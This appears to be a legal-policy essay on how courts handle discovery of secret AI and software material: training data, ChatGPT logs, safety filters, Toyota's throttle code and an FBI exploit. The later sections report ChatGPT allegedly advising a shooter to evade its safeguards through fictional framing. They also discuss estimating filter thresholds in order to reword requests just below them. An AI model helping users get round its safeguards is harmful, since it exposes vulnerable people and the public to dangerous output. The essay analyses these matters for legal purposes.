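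The owner then loads the code onto a secured computer that isn't connected to the internet or to other computers. The computer is kept in a secured room, usually at the office of the owner's lawyers. The reviewers can read and search the code but can't copy it onto any device. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure they aren't recording or copying anything.

Reviewers can ask for paper copies of limited portions of the code that they need for court papers, expert reports, depositions or trial, but not just to read the code more comfortably. The model order sets no page limit, so parties often agree on one, as Micron and Yangtze did. It also has no specific rule on handwritten notes, but parties commonly allow them as long as reviewers don't copy code into them. The rules on storing printouts and logging inspections resemble those in the Micron case, and the receiving side can't scan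 the pages.

The experts describe what they found in reports, which the lawyers can ask to file under seal. The model order leaves the use of secret material at trial to a separate agreement or ruling. After the case ends, each side normally has 60 days to return or destroy what it received, but its lawyers may keep an archive that includes the expert reports. A law firm could therefore hold a detailed description of the code for years after the secure computer is gone. Expert reports can leak, as one did in Apple's patent case with Samsung.

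Training data is harder to inspect this way because there is too much of it to read page by page. The experts have to search it instead, which takes computing power and specialized software. At a hearing on September 12, 2024, OpenAI told the court in the Times case that it had no tools for searching its training datasets efficiently. It offered the publishers a "sandbox" instead, and the court accepted.

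News Plaintiffs (2026), a motion for sanctions by the Times and other publishers suing OpenAI, describes the inspection. Their lawyers and experts had to fly to San Francisco and use OpenAI's laptops in a single room. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had provided in advance, and it shut down searches that were still running. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

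This is the publishers' side of the story, and they want OpenAI to pay for the time their people spent in the room. OpenAI blamed the erasure on a configuration change the publishers had requested. But the publishers complained to the court about these problems as they happened, which makes their account more credible than if they had first raised them in 2026.

As far as anyone has reported, the sandbox protected OpenAI's data well, but it also gave OpenAI control over the other side's work. An owner that runs the computer can slow the inspection, by accident or on purpose, and may be able to see what the experts are searching for. A court could reduce this problem by having a neutral technician run the machine, approving the software in advance, and requiring backups of the experts' results. These measures would not require the data to leave the building.

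### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated their articles to users, a behavior AI researchers call regurgitation. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversation logs. In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion. They then asked the court for 120 million and eventually agreed to OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

The two sides then disputed the terms of their agreement. The publishers thought OpenAI would hand over the whole sample, while OpenAI said it had only offered to search the sample for relevant conversations. OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' estimate that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of ChatGPT conversations related to their works. In a sample of 20 million, that would be 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI proposed to find these by searching for matching text, and to provide statistics about the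 rest without revealing what users had written.

On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. Her two-page order cited *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers suing the maker of the AI model Claude had obtained an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that the comparison was poor because Anthropic had offered its sample voluntarily, so the judge in that case never had to decide whether users' privacy was a reason to refuse.

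On December 3, Wang refused to reconsider. OpenAI was relying on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. She reasoned that even conversations with no trace of the publishers' articles were relevant, because they could support that defense by showing what else people do with ChatGPT.

According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, she thought users were protected well enough because the sample contained a tiny share of the stored conversations, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and the existing protective order would cover the logs. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had relied on an appellate decision about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein found that its users had a weaker privacy interest because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody questioned its right to keep them.

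Stein also rejected OpenAI's argument that Wang had to use the least burdensome way to get the evidence. Despite an apparent conflict, this is consistent with Rule 26(b)(2)(C), because a filtered set of conversations would not have given the publishers the same evidence. They would have had to trust OpenAI to choose the search terms, run the search and report everything it found, and they could not have tested other theories on the logs left out.

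MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Stein found Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". He might have upheld a more cautious order under the same standard, so the decision does not establish that plaintiffs always get the full sample.

Sampling keeps most users' conversations from being disclosed, but it doesn't protect users whose conversations are in the sample. As OpenAI argued in its objections, removing names and contact details doesn't necessarily make a conversation anonymous or harmless, because a user may have described an immigration problem or a secret trading strategy in detail. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the protective order, which relies on the lawyers and experts to keep the logs secure.

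OpenAI then over-redacted the sample it produced in December, using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. Wang said at a hearing in January that OpenAI had added layers of redaction "to the point that the data is unusable". De-identification can therefore fail by removing too little to protect users or so much that the evidence is useless. A judge could catch either problem by having both sides examine a few thousand redacted conversations before the developer processes millions.

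The publishers also say OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had chosen for the sample, partly because it had deleted some of them and partly because of a processing error. They say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up their articles online. If they are right, the sample understates how much ChatGPT used their work, and the error would be hard to detect without access to the original logs.

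In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, after working out with the plaintiffs how to protect users' privacy. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI copyright suits, quotes the order. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs are particularly valuable because they date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block regurgitation. They could show what the model did without the filter.

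### Safeguards as evidence

Discovery in the copyright suits has also covered some of the methods developers use to control their models. Revealing a copyright filter is less dangerous than revealing a filter that blocks requests for weapons, but the legal argument for disclosure is similar, because in both cases the plaintiff wants to know what the developer did to prevent the harm and how well it worked.

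In *Kadrey*, the authors asked for the data Meta had used to fine-tune Llama, that is, to train it further on selected examples to change its behavior. Meta sorted its safety data into categories, including intellectual property, weapons, child sexual exploitation, and suicide and self-harm. The authors wanted the intellectual property data, any books Meta had used in the other categories, and the raw material from which Meta had prepared the datasets.

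On January 8, 2025, Hixson ordered Meta to produce the intellectual property data. The two sides disputed whether it contained text from the books, and testimony from Meta employee Nikolay Bashlykov was ambiguous. Hixson explained in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 374* (2025) that the authors only had to show that looking was worthwhile, without first proving that their text was there. Meta argued that any copies would duplicate the training data it had already produced, but Hixson thought a second copy, made for a different kind of training, could be a separate infringement.

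He refused the data for the other safety categories because the authors' request concerned only efforts to stop Llama from reproducing copyrighted material. He also refused the raw data. Meta had reported in its Llama 2 paper that it set aside millions of low-quality examples and used 27,540 better ones, so producing the raw data would have been a huge burden for little benefit.

Hixson's approach would be useful in a case where disclosing the safeguards was more dangerous, because he considered different kinds of safety data separately instead of treating them all alike. But he let Meta withhold the weapons data because it was irrelevant, not because it was dangerous, and he did not discuss what a leak might do. In a suit over a chatbot that encouraged self-harm, the same reasoning would favor producing the self-harm data.

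The publishers suing OpenAI wanted testimony about Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on regurgitation. Under Rule 30(b)(6), a company asked to testify must choose a witness and prepare that person to answer on its behalf. OpenAI chose Vinnie Monaco, an employee who had worked on the project. Monaco testified on January 27, 2026.

Monaco could not estimate how many times OpenAI had evaluated its filter or say whether the filter covered the Times' articles. He had spent two to five hours preparing for three topics and had spoken only to OpenAI's lawyers. After reading the transcript and watching the video in private, Wang found in March that Monaco was not properly prepared and that repeated objections by OpenAI's lawyer had obstructed the questioning. Wang's *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition* (2026), dated April 7, counts more than 200 objections and more than 40 uses of "don't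 know" in Monaco's answers.

OpenAI had to produce Monaco for another three and a half hours of testimony on April 8. Wang put off deciding on sanctions but warned that she might treat some of his answers as admissions by OpenAI. Several details about the filter are redacted in the public version of her opinion, which let her enforce the publishers' right to testimony without publicly revealing how the filter worked.

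The publishers say the second deposition showed that OpenAI had misled them and the court for two years. According to their motion, Monaco admitted that OpenAI could already search large collections of conversations and had searched for their content. In May 2025, he had sworn that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content and would have to design one. The key passages of the new testimony are redacted, so an outsider can't tell whether the two statements contradict each other.

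The publishers filed the motion on July 9, 2026. They want Wang to treat it as proved that ChatGPT's logs contained "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their articles, and to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. There appears to be no ruling yet.

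Taking testimony before ordering access to a system worked for WhatsApp. Whatever Wang decides, this dispute shows that it works much less well if the company sends a witness who doesn't know the answers. A judge who accepts testimony instead of a filter's code could first require the developer to state in writing how often it tested the filter and what the results were, so that the witness would have to explain specific figures.

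### Experts who put secrets into AI tools

An expert can now leak protected material unintentionally by pasting it into a chatbot, because the company that runs the chatbot may store the text or use it to train a model. The risk is a particular concern for AI developers because that company may be a competitor. For example, an expert who asked Grok to explain a passage of OpenAI's code would be sending the passage to xAI.

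In spring 2026, three federal courts considered how protective orders should deal with this risk. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, decided in Kansas on March 25, the court barred the parties from uploading any discovery material, even if it wasn't confidential, to public AI tools, but allowed more secure, closed ones. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* explains that the court thought it would be practically impossible to retrieve or delete data once a model had absorbed it. The court also worried that parties would produce less, or redact more, if they feared their documents would end up in a chatbot.

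Five days later, in *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado court set conditions for using AI tools instead. A party could put confidential material into an AI tool only if the provider's contract prohibited training on the material, restricted its disclosure to others, and let the party have it deleted on request. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026), the parties also had to keep documents proving they had complied. The court made one party name the AI tool it had used with confidential material. It accepted that these conditions would be hard on people without lawyers, who often can't afford a business account, but thought the risk of disclosure mattered more.

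In *Litton v. Roblox*, a group of 28 injury suits in the Northern District of California, the defendants wanted to add rules about AI tools to the model protective order. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang refused on May 27 because his standing order for civil cases already covered the subject. The standing order requires anyone using AI to obey the protective order and to keep records, such as a log of prompts, that prove they did.

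eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* criticizes this as circular: the defendants wanted to change the protective order because it did not deal with AI, and Kang answered with a rule telling people to follow the protective order. The criticism is mostly fair. An ordinary protective order forbids showing secrets to unapproved people, and a judge might decide that this includes the company behind a chatbot, but an expert shouldn't have to guess. The requirement to keep prompts is useful, though, because it would help a court work out what had leaked.

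The published accounts of these rulings don't describe any expert leaking secrets this way, so the courts seem to have been acting on a foreseeable risk. None of the rulings concerned an AI developer's internals. The conditions in *Morgan* might be enough for business emails, but they still allow a copy to sit on another company's servers, protected mainly by a contract. For secret code or misuse filters, a court could forbid outside AI tools and let the experts use an open-weight model installed on the inspection computer. The ban would also have to cover notes, printouts and draft reports, because experts take those out of the room.

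### Whether a court has ordered model weights

The orders in *Tremblay*, *Kadrey*, *Andersen* and the publishers' suits against OpenAI concerned data, code, conversations and testimony. None required a developer to produce a model's weights, though a court may have ordered this in another case. *Concord* and *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a dispute over an image generator, may have involved requests for weights or for direct testing of a model. Parties often settle such requests by agreement, which leaves no ruling.

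A June 15, 2026 order in *Disney v. Midjourney* mentions "model weights", but it applies to the film studios suing Midjourney. Midjourney wanted to know about the studios' own use of AI, partly to support its fair use defense. The order, quoted in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026), required the studios to produce documents "sufficient to show" any work on AI image or video tools for consumers that featured the disputed characters, including training datasets, data sources or model weights. A studio could probably comply with documents describing a model, and the order doesn't clearly require it to hand over a working copy.

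Some plaintiffs have had no reason to ask for weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and Stability AI published those of its image generator Stable Diffusion, so experts could download and test them. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a judge would order a developer to produce secret weights.

When a developer keeps its weights secret, a plaintiff can still test the model through the public product. Disney and the other studios typed prompts into Midjourney and put the resulting images in their complaint, and the Times filed examples of ChatGPT's answers with its complaint. Such tests are cheap and safe, but they show only how the product behaves with its current filters. The 88 million older ChatGPT logs may contain some of the evidence that the publishers could otherwise have gotten only by testing the unfiltered model.

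A plaintiff's own tests can also mislead. Midjourney asked for the prompts that the studios had tried but left out of their complaint, arguing that without them the studios could misrepresent images they had engineered. The court refused because the unused prompts would reveal the lawyers' thinking, and it considered them trivial next to the tens of millions of subscriber prompts involving the studios' characters. Tushnet, a law professor, objects that the ruling makes it harder to find out how much effort it took to get past Midjourney's safeguards. A court could avoid the problem by having a neutral expert run an agreed set of prompts on the developer's computers and report every result.

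## Injury suits: Toyota's throttle code and chatbot safety systems

People who say that software injured them usually have to show how it failed, which can be much harder than finding copies of a work, as copyright plaintiffs try to do. In *Bookout v. Toyota*, which reached a jury in Oklahoma in October 2013, experts read the code that controlled a car's engine to try to show how the code had failed. Families who blame chatbots for deaths and injuries are now suing AI developers, and they mostly need evidence of what the developers knew and decided.

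### The review of Toyota's code

In September 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry sped out of control and crashed into an embankment. The crash severely injured the driver, 76-year-old Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Bookout and Schwarz's family blamed the electronic throttle control, in which a computer decides how far to open the engine's throttle when the driver presses the gas pedal. Toyota's lawyer suggested that Bookout had pumped the gas pedal by mistake and pressed the brake too late, according to a news report that Koopman (2014) quotes. Philip Koopman and Michael Barr were the two software experts who testified for the plaintiffs.

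In April 2011, during wider litigation over sudden acceleration, Toyota had agreed to open its source code to review, which it expected to help its case. "We are confident the evidence will show that no such defect exists," it said in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases* (2011).

The review began in January 2012. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) writes that he led seven engineers who read the code in a secure room near his home in Maryland. They worked under confidentiality agreements and examined code from roughly the 2002 to 2010 model years. Guards made sure nobody carried paper in or out or wore a belt or watch, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consulting firm that has long criticized Toyota's handling of the problem. The work took more than 20 months and produced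 two rounds of expert reports. Lawyers for many plaintiffs had hired Barr, so the same room was used for several lawsuits.

EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware* reports that Barr concluded the code was of unreasonable quality and contained bugs that could make a car accelerate on its own. His main concern was a part of the program known at the trial as Task X, which calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran several of the checks meant to catch a throttle failure. He called this safety design a "house of cards". If a corrupted bit of memory stopped Task X, the throttle could stay open and those checks would stop working at the same moment.

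The jury awarded Bookout and Schwarz's family a total of $3 million. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed the jury to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could set them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013). This was the first jury verdict against Toyota in an injury case over unintended acceleration. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed the experts' evidence.

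### What the inspection added, and what it could not prove

Federal investigators had reached a very different conclusion in February 2011. In March 2010, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had asked NASA to investigate whether electronics could explain the reports of sudden acceleration. The investigators bombarded cars with electromagnetic radiation to try to make the throttle malfunction, and found no solid evidence that it did. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas," Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said, according to IEEE Spectrum. NASA's engineers were more cautious and wrote that a lack of proof did not rule out an electronic cause.

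NHTSA and NASA also had unrestricted access to Toyota's designs and 280,000 lines of its code, WardsAuto reported, so access alone does not explain Barr's success. His team had about twice as long and worked for people who wanted to find a defect. It also checked Toyota's claims about the hardware. According to EDN, Toyota claimed that the main processor in the 2005 Camry had memory that could detect and correct its own errors, but it did not. Anyone who relied on that claim would have greatly underestimated the danger of a corrupted bit.

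A few hundred hours of testing a car from outside will probably miss this kind of fault, because a bit might flip at the wrong moment only once in millions of hours of driving. Somebody who has read the code can see what would happen if the bit flipped, then flip it deliberately and watch how the car responds.

The experts had stronger evidence that the software could fail than that it did fail in Bookout's car. A corrupted bit leaves no trace once the engine is off, so nobody could show that Task X had failed. The Camry left about 150 feet of skid marks, which the plaintiffs took as a sign that she was braking against an open throttle, but the marks could also fit Toyota's account that she braked too late. Toyota called its own software expert, from the engineering firm Exponent, and continued to deny that its cars had a safety defect. Barr's criticism of the code's overall quality doesn't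 settle whether it failed in the crash either, because badly written code can still work.

The jury only had to decide which explanation was more likely, and it had good reason to take the experts seriously. Still, *Bookout* is better evidence that a long inspection can find a serious hazard than that the hazard caused the crash.

Outsiders also can't easily say which review was right. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely hard for independent experts to work out how the government had reached its conclusions. Most of the code Barr read is still secret. Guarded inspection lets a jury hear from both sides' experts, but other engineers can't check those experts' work afterward.

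### What chatbot plaintiffs are looking for

Bookout's car kept no record of what its software was doing at the time of the crash. A chatbot usually leaves a transcript, and a family that finds it already has much of the evidence. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). He could count them without seeing anything inside OpenAI. A transcript can't show whether the company noticed the danger or had decided to accept it.

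Lawyers normally exchange discovery requests without filing them on the public docket, so the complaints are the best guide to what these plaintiffs want. Most of what follows is therefore allegation.

The most detailed example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They already had his conversations with ChatGPT. In their complaint, they alleged that OpenAI "had the ability to identify and stop dangerous conversations" and to send messages to a human reviewer, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also alleged that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for harmful content, had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence.

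It is unclear whether OpenAI recorded those scores at the time or the family's lawyers calculated them later with the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to software developers. Scores calculated later would show only that OpenAI could have spotted the danger, while scores in its own records would show that its system did, and those records might also show whether anyone acted.

The Raines later added a claim that OpenAI had taken suicide prevention off its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take care in risky situations". By their figures, reported in TechCrunch's *OpenAI requested memorial attendee list in ChatGPT suicide lawsuit*, Adam then went from dozens of chats a day in January 2025, with 1.6 percent containing self-harm content, to 300 a day in April, with 17 percent. The timing is suggestive, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have talked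 more about self-harm under either rule. OpenAI's tests of the old and new rules, if it ran any, would be much better evidence.

The family also alleged that OpenAI had cut safety testing to release its GPT-4o model sooner, in May 2024. To prove this, they would need the original test plan, records of the tests OpenAI actually ran and any objections from its staff.

Other plaintiffs want to know why a company's internal warning had no lasting effect. In a suit filed in April 2026, a woman identified as Jane Doe said that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports her allegation that OpenAI's automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and shut it down, but a human reviewer restored it the next day. Testing ChatGPT would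 not reveal the reviewer's reasons, which would be in a review log if the reviewer wrote them down.

The suits over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raise a similar question. OpenAI banned the shooter's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, but did not alert the police, and the shooter opened another account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized for not alerting the police. The plaintiffs, who include victims, their families and the provincial government, will presumably want the records of that decision.

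OpenAI's defenses may make such records harder to withhold. In *Raine*, it argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions, as Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. A plaintiff can't answer that argument without knowing which safeguards were in place. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. To answer that, a plaintiff needs to know what the monitoring system picked up.

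### What courts have done so far

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* could have produced the first important ruling on a chatbot's safety records. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. The judge let it proceed and said she was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by FIRE, a free-speech group that disagrees with the judge.

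In written testimony for a Senate hearing, Garcia (2025) said that she had not been allowed to see her son Sewell's last messages because Character.AI claimed they were trade secrets. This is her account, but the trade-secret claim seems weak. Sewell had seen the whole conversation, so it could hardly contain much about the company's technology that it hid from users.

No court appears to have ruled publicly on the point. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle, and the judge dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). In February, lawyers were arguing over fees from the pending settlement (Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). There is no report that the case has reopened.

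*Raine* is still pending. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined it with 11 other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) put all the cases on hold until a judge took charge of them. The lawyers still had to discuss disputes about discovery already under way, but neither side could file a discovery motion. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). News coverage does not mention any order in these cases requiring or refusing disclosure of OpenAI's moderation records or test reports, though the docket may contain one.

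The day after she sued, Doe filed an urgent request for faster discovery, *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026). The judge kept the man's account blocked. It is unclear whether the judge also granted her faster discovery.

The most informative ruling came on December 3, 2026, in the Tumbler Ridge suits. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the Northern District of California refused OpenAI's request to keep all the shooter's conversations under seal, because the company had not given specific, compelling reasons. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and a US statute on stored communications. The police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley called the reference to privacy law "vague".

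She made an exception for conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives and other weapons. The release set for December 8 will omit them while the parties draft a narrow proposal for sealing them. The plaintiffs had requested these redactions.

Corley was deciding what the public could read, and the plaintiffs already had the conversations, so the ruling doesn't settle whether OpenAI must give them anything else. But it is one of the few decisions in which a judge dealt with material from an AI developer that could help somebody hurt people. Corley separated the dangerous passages from the rest and did not accept that a danger in some of the logs justified hiding all of them.

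Outside the lawsuits, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and in October OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

More demands for disclosure are likely. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, although they share lawyers (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). A federal judge has also refused to pause a wrongful death suit that overlaps with the San Francisco cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). If every court orders its own production, copies of the same sensitive records could end up in a dozen law firms. The judges could reduce this risk by agreeing on one inspection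 site for all the cases, as the lawyers suing Toyota in effect did.

### Safety records or the model itself

The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety tests and safeguards, failed to warn users and designed a defective product. Each claim requires different evidence.

| What the plaintiff has to show | Most useful records | When the model itself would help |
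|---|---|---|
| Negligence: the developer did not take reasonable care | Test plans and results, changes to safety rules, logs of human reviews | To find out whether a test the developer skipped would have exposed the problem |
| Failure to warn: the developer knew or should have known of a risk and did not tell users | Reports of earlier incidents, staff warnings, research on vulnerable users | Rarely |
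| Design defect: the product was unreasonably dangerous | Comparisons of different designs, proposals for safeguards that the developer rejected | To test whether another safeguard would have changed the answers |
| Causation: the failure contributed to the injury | The full conversation, moderation scores, the user's medical history | To see how the same version responds when a setting changes |

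The records matter most for the first two claims because those claims are about people's decisions. The design defect claim is the most likely to require access to the model. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI might argue that a stricter filter would have blocked too many harmless conversations, such as those with people seeking support after a relative's suicide. It would probably rely on its own tests, and the plaintiffs could fairly ask to run their own.

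Plaintiffs would need to test the version of ChatGPT that the injured person used, not just the current public version, with the same system prompt and any memories that ChatGPT had stored about the person. Models can answer the same message differently each time, so an expert would have to repeat the conversation many times and count how often the answer was harmful. The developer could let the expert run these tests on the developer's computers, without handing over a copy of the weights. But the developer would have to keep the old version working, and plaintiffs would be wise to ask for that early, before the developer retires it or changes the systems around it.

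Records can be unreliable because the developer wrote them. Toyota's claim about its computer memory was wrong, and OpenAI's witness in the copyright litigation did not know how often the company had tested one of its filters. If a developer offers a summary of its safety tests, a judge could let the plaintiff's expert compare part of it with the raw results.

### Whether disclosing filters helps people evade them

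A developer's objection that disclosure would help people evade its filters is serious for some records and weak for others.

It applies most clearly to the phrases that trigger a filter and the threshold score at which the system intervenes. Someone who knew these could keep rewording a request until it scored just below the threshold. Even with only the scores for one user's messages, someone could roughly estimate the threshold by comparing them with ChatGPT's responses. The conversations from 33 lawsuits would allow a much better estimate.

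The argument is weak for records such as a memo about whether to delay a release, or the date on which OpenAI changed a rule. Disclosing these may embarrass the company, but it would hardly help anyone trying to get dangerous answers from a chatbot. These records are also often the most important evidence for proving negligence.

Secrecy hasn't stopped people from getting around the filters, either. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT itself gave the Tumbler Ridge shooter instructions for avoiding its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. That report weakens any claim that a leak would reveal this trick. Publishing the rest of the rules could still do harm, because a full list could reveal gaps that nobody has found yet.

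The precautions a court needs also depend on who might misuse the information. The person most likely to get around a self-harm filter is a user in distress, such as a teenager, who is not going to steal the details from a law firm. The risk comes mainly from court filings and trial exhibits that the press might quote, so sealing a few pages would remove most of it. A terrorist group or a hostile government might well try to steal the details of a filter against weapons requests, so a judge would have more reason to keep them on a guarded computer or let only a neutral expert see them.

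In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI's reported arguments for sealing concerned privacy and the police investigation, not evasion. If it raises evasion later, it should have to say which rules a leak would weaken and whether it still uses them. A plaintiff who claims that the limit was too high would need the number, and a judge could let only outside lawyers and experts see it. Most of the other plaintiffs could prove their claims with the number blacked out.

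## Government secrecy: the FBI's browser exploit and the state secrets privilege

In the 2016 criminal case *United States v. Michaud*, Judge Robert Bryan of the federal court in Tacoma, Washington, had to decide whether an FBI hacking tool was too dangerous to show to the defense's experts. Hamilton never had to rule on this for Pegasus and WhatsApp's experts. Bryan let the government keep the code secret, but the government had to give up the prosecution.

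In early 2015, the FBI took over Playpen, a website for sharing child sexual abuse images, and ran it for two weeks to identify its anonymous users. The FBI used a hacking program that exploited a browser flaw. The operation led to at least 137 prosecutions, according to TechCentral.ie's *US DoJ drops child porn case to avoid disclosing Tor exploit* (2017). One defendant, Jay Michaud, a school administrator from Vancouver, Washington, asked for the program's full code.

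### The rulings in *Michaud*

The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Procedural History and Case Status* (2016) recounts the dispute. In December 2015, the government said it would hand over the code, then changed its mind. Michaud's lawyers offered to accept any security measure, including review at a secure government site by an expert with a security clearance. On February 17, 2016, Bryan ordered disclosure. He reasoned that because the government said it had caught Michaud by hacking, it was fair to ask how. He thought the existing protective order would keep the answer safe.

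The government asked him to reconsider, and on May 12 he heard its reasons in private, without the defense. He then ruled that the government did not have to disclose the full code, even under a protective order. What persuaded him is not in the public record.

Bryan still thought Michaud needed the code. The government had argued that it would not help Michaud and that his lawyers were only guessing at what it might show. Bryan replied that Michaud did not have to accept the government's assurances, and could hardly prove what was in code he had never seen. Even evidence that did not support his defense could be useful to him, because a defendant who learns how strong the case against him is may decide to plead guilty.

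Michaud therefore had a right to see code that the government had a right to withhold, and Bryan had to decide which side to put at a disadvantage. On May 25 he excluded the evidence the FBI had obtained with the tool but did not dismiss the charges, as The Register (2016) reported.

Prosecutors appealed, then dropped the appeal, according to *Feds may let Playpen child porn suspect go* (2017). In March 2017, they asked Bryan to dismiss the case because they could not prove it without the excluded evidence. "Disclosure is not currently an option," they wrote. Bryan granted the request on March 6.

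The dismissal was without prejudice, so the government could charge Michaud again. Riana Pfefferkorn, a cryptography fellow at Stanford CIS, suggested in *The Feds Would Rather Drop a Child Porn Case* that prosecutors might be waiting until the tool had become public or stopped working. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, complained that it could not fix flaws the FBI would not reveal.

### A secrecy ruling that did not survive the trial

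Bryan handled another Playpen case, *United States v. Tippens*, under the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets a judge protect classified information in a criminal case. But if a secrecy order stops the defendant from using such information, the judge must dismiss the charges or find another remedy. Motherboard reported that Michaud's lawyers had accused the government of avoiding the act by saying that the exploit itself was not classified.

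David Tippens argued that the FBI's tool might have let someone else into his computer, who could have planted the images. In November 2016, after another private hearing, Bryan ruled that the code was classified and would not help Tippens enough to require disclosure. He relied partly on the government's statement that the parts it had already disclosed were enough to test his theory. Tippens then pointed out that a software update might have fixed the browser flaw, which would leave little reason for secrecy. Bryan answered that the code was still classified and he had no power to change that.

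At trial in March 2017, Tippens offered documents, apparently from WikiLeaks, about the government's ability to hack a computer without leaving a trace. The government objected that they were classified, although anyone could read them online, and Bryan excluded them. He then dismissed two of the three charges, leaving one possession charge. He explained in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Government's Motion Seeking Clarification of This Court's Order* (2017) that the government "may have misstated" how the code related to Tippens's theory.

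This shows a serious risk of private hearings, where a technical mistake may not become obvious until trial. A neutral expert at the first hearing could have checked whether the disclosed parts were enough.

### Why other courts refused disclosure

Other defendants in the Playpen cases asked for the code and got neither the code nor a remedy. In *United States v. Jean* (2018), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a trial judge's refusal to order disclosure. The judge had concluded from the testimony of Jean's own expert that the chance of the code helping him was "vanishingly small". A Virginia court also denied a request for the exploit's source code in *United States v. McLamb*. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit ruled against a defendant who had been offered government data to check for errors but had not used it.

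The rulings differed partly because Michaud had better evidence. Bryan was impressed by a declaration from Vlad Tsyrklevich, a defense expert, about why the code mattered. The law also differs between regions. Bryan followed Ninth Circuit decisions that let defendants see evidence to help them choose a defense or decide whether to plead guilty. The Sixth Circuit wanted at least some evidence of government wrongdoing before it would override the government's claim of secrecy.

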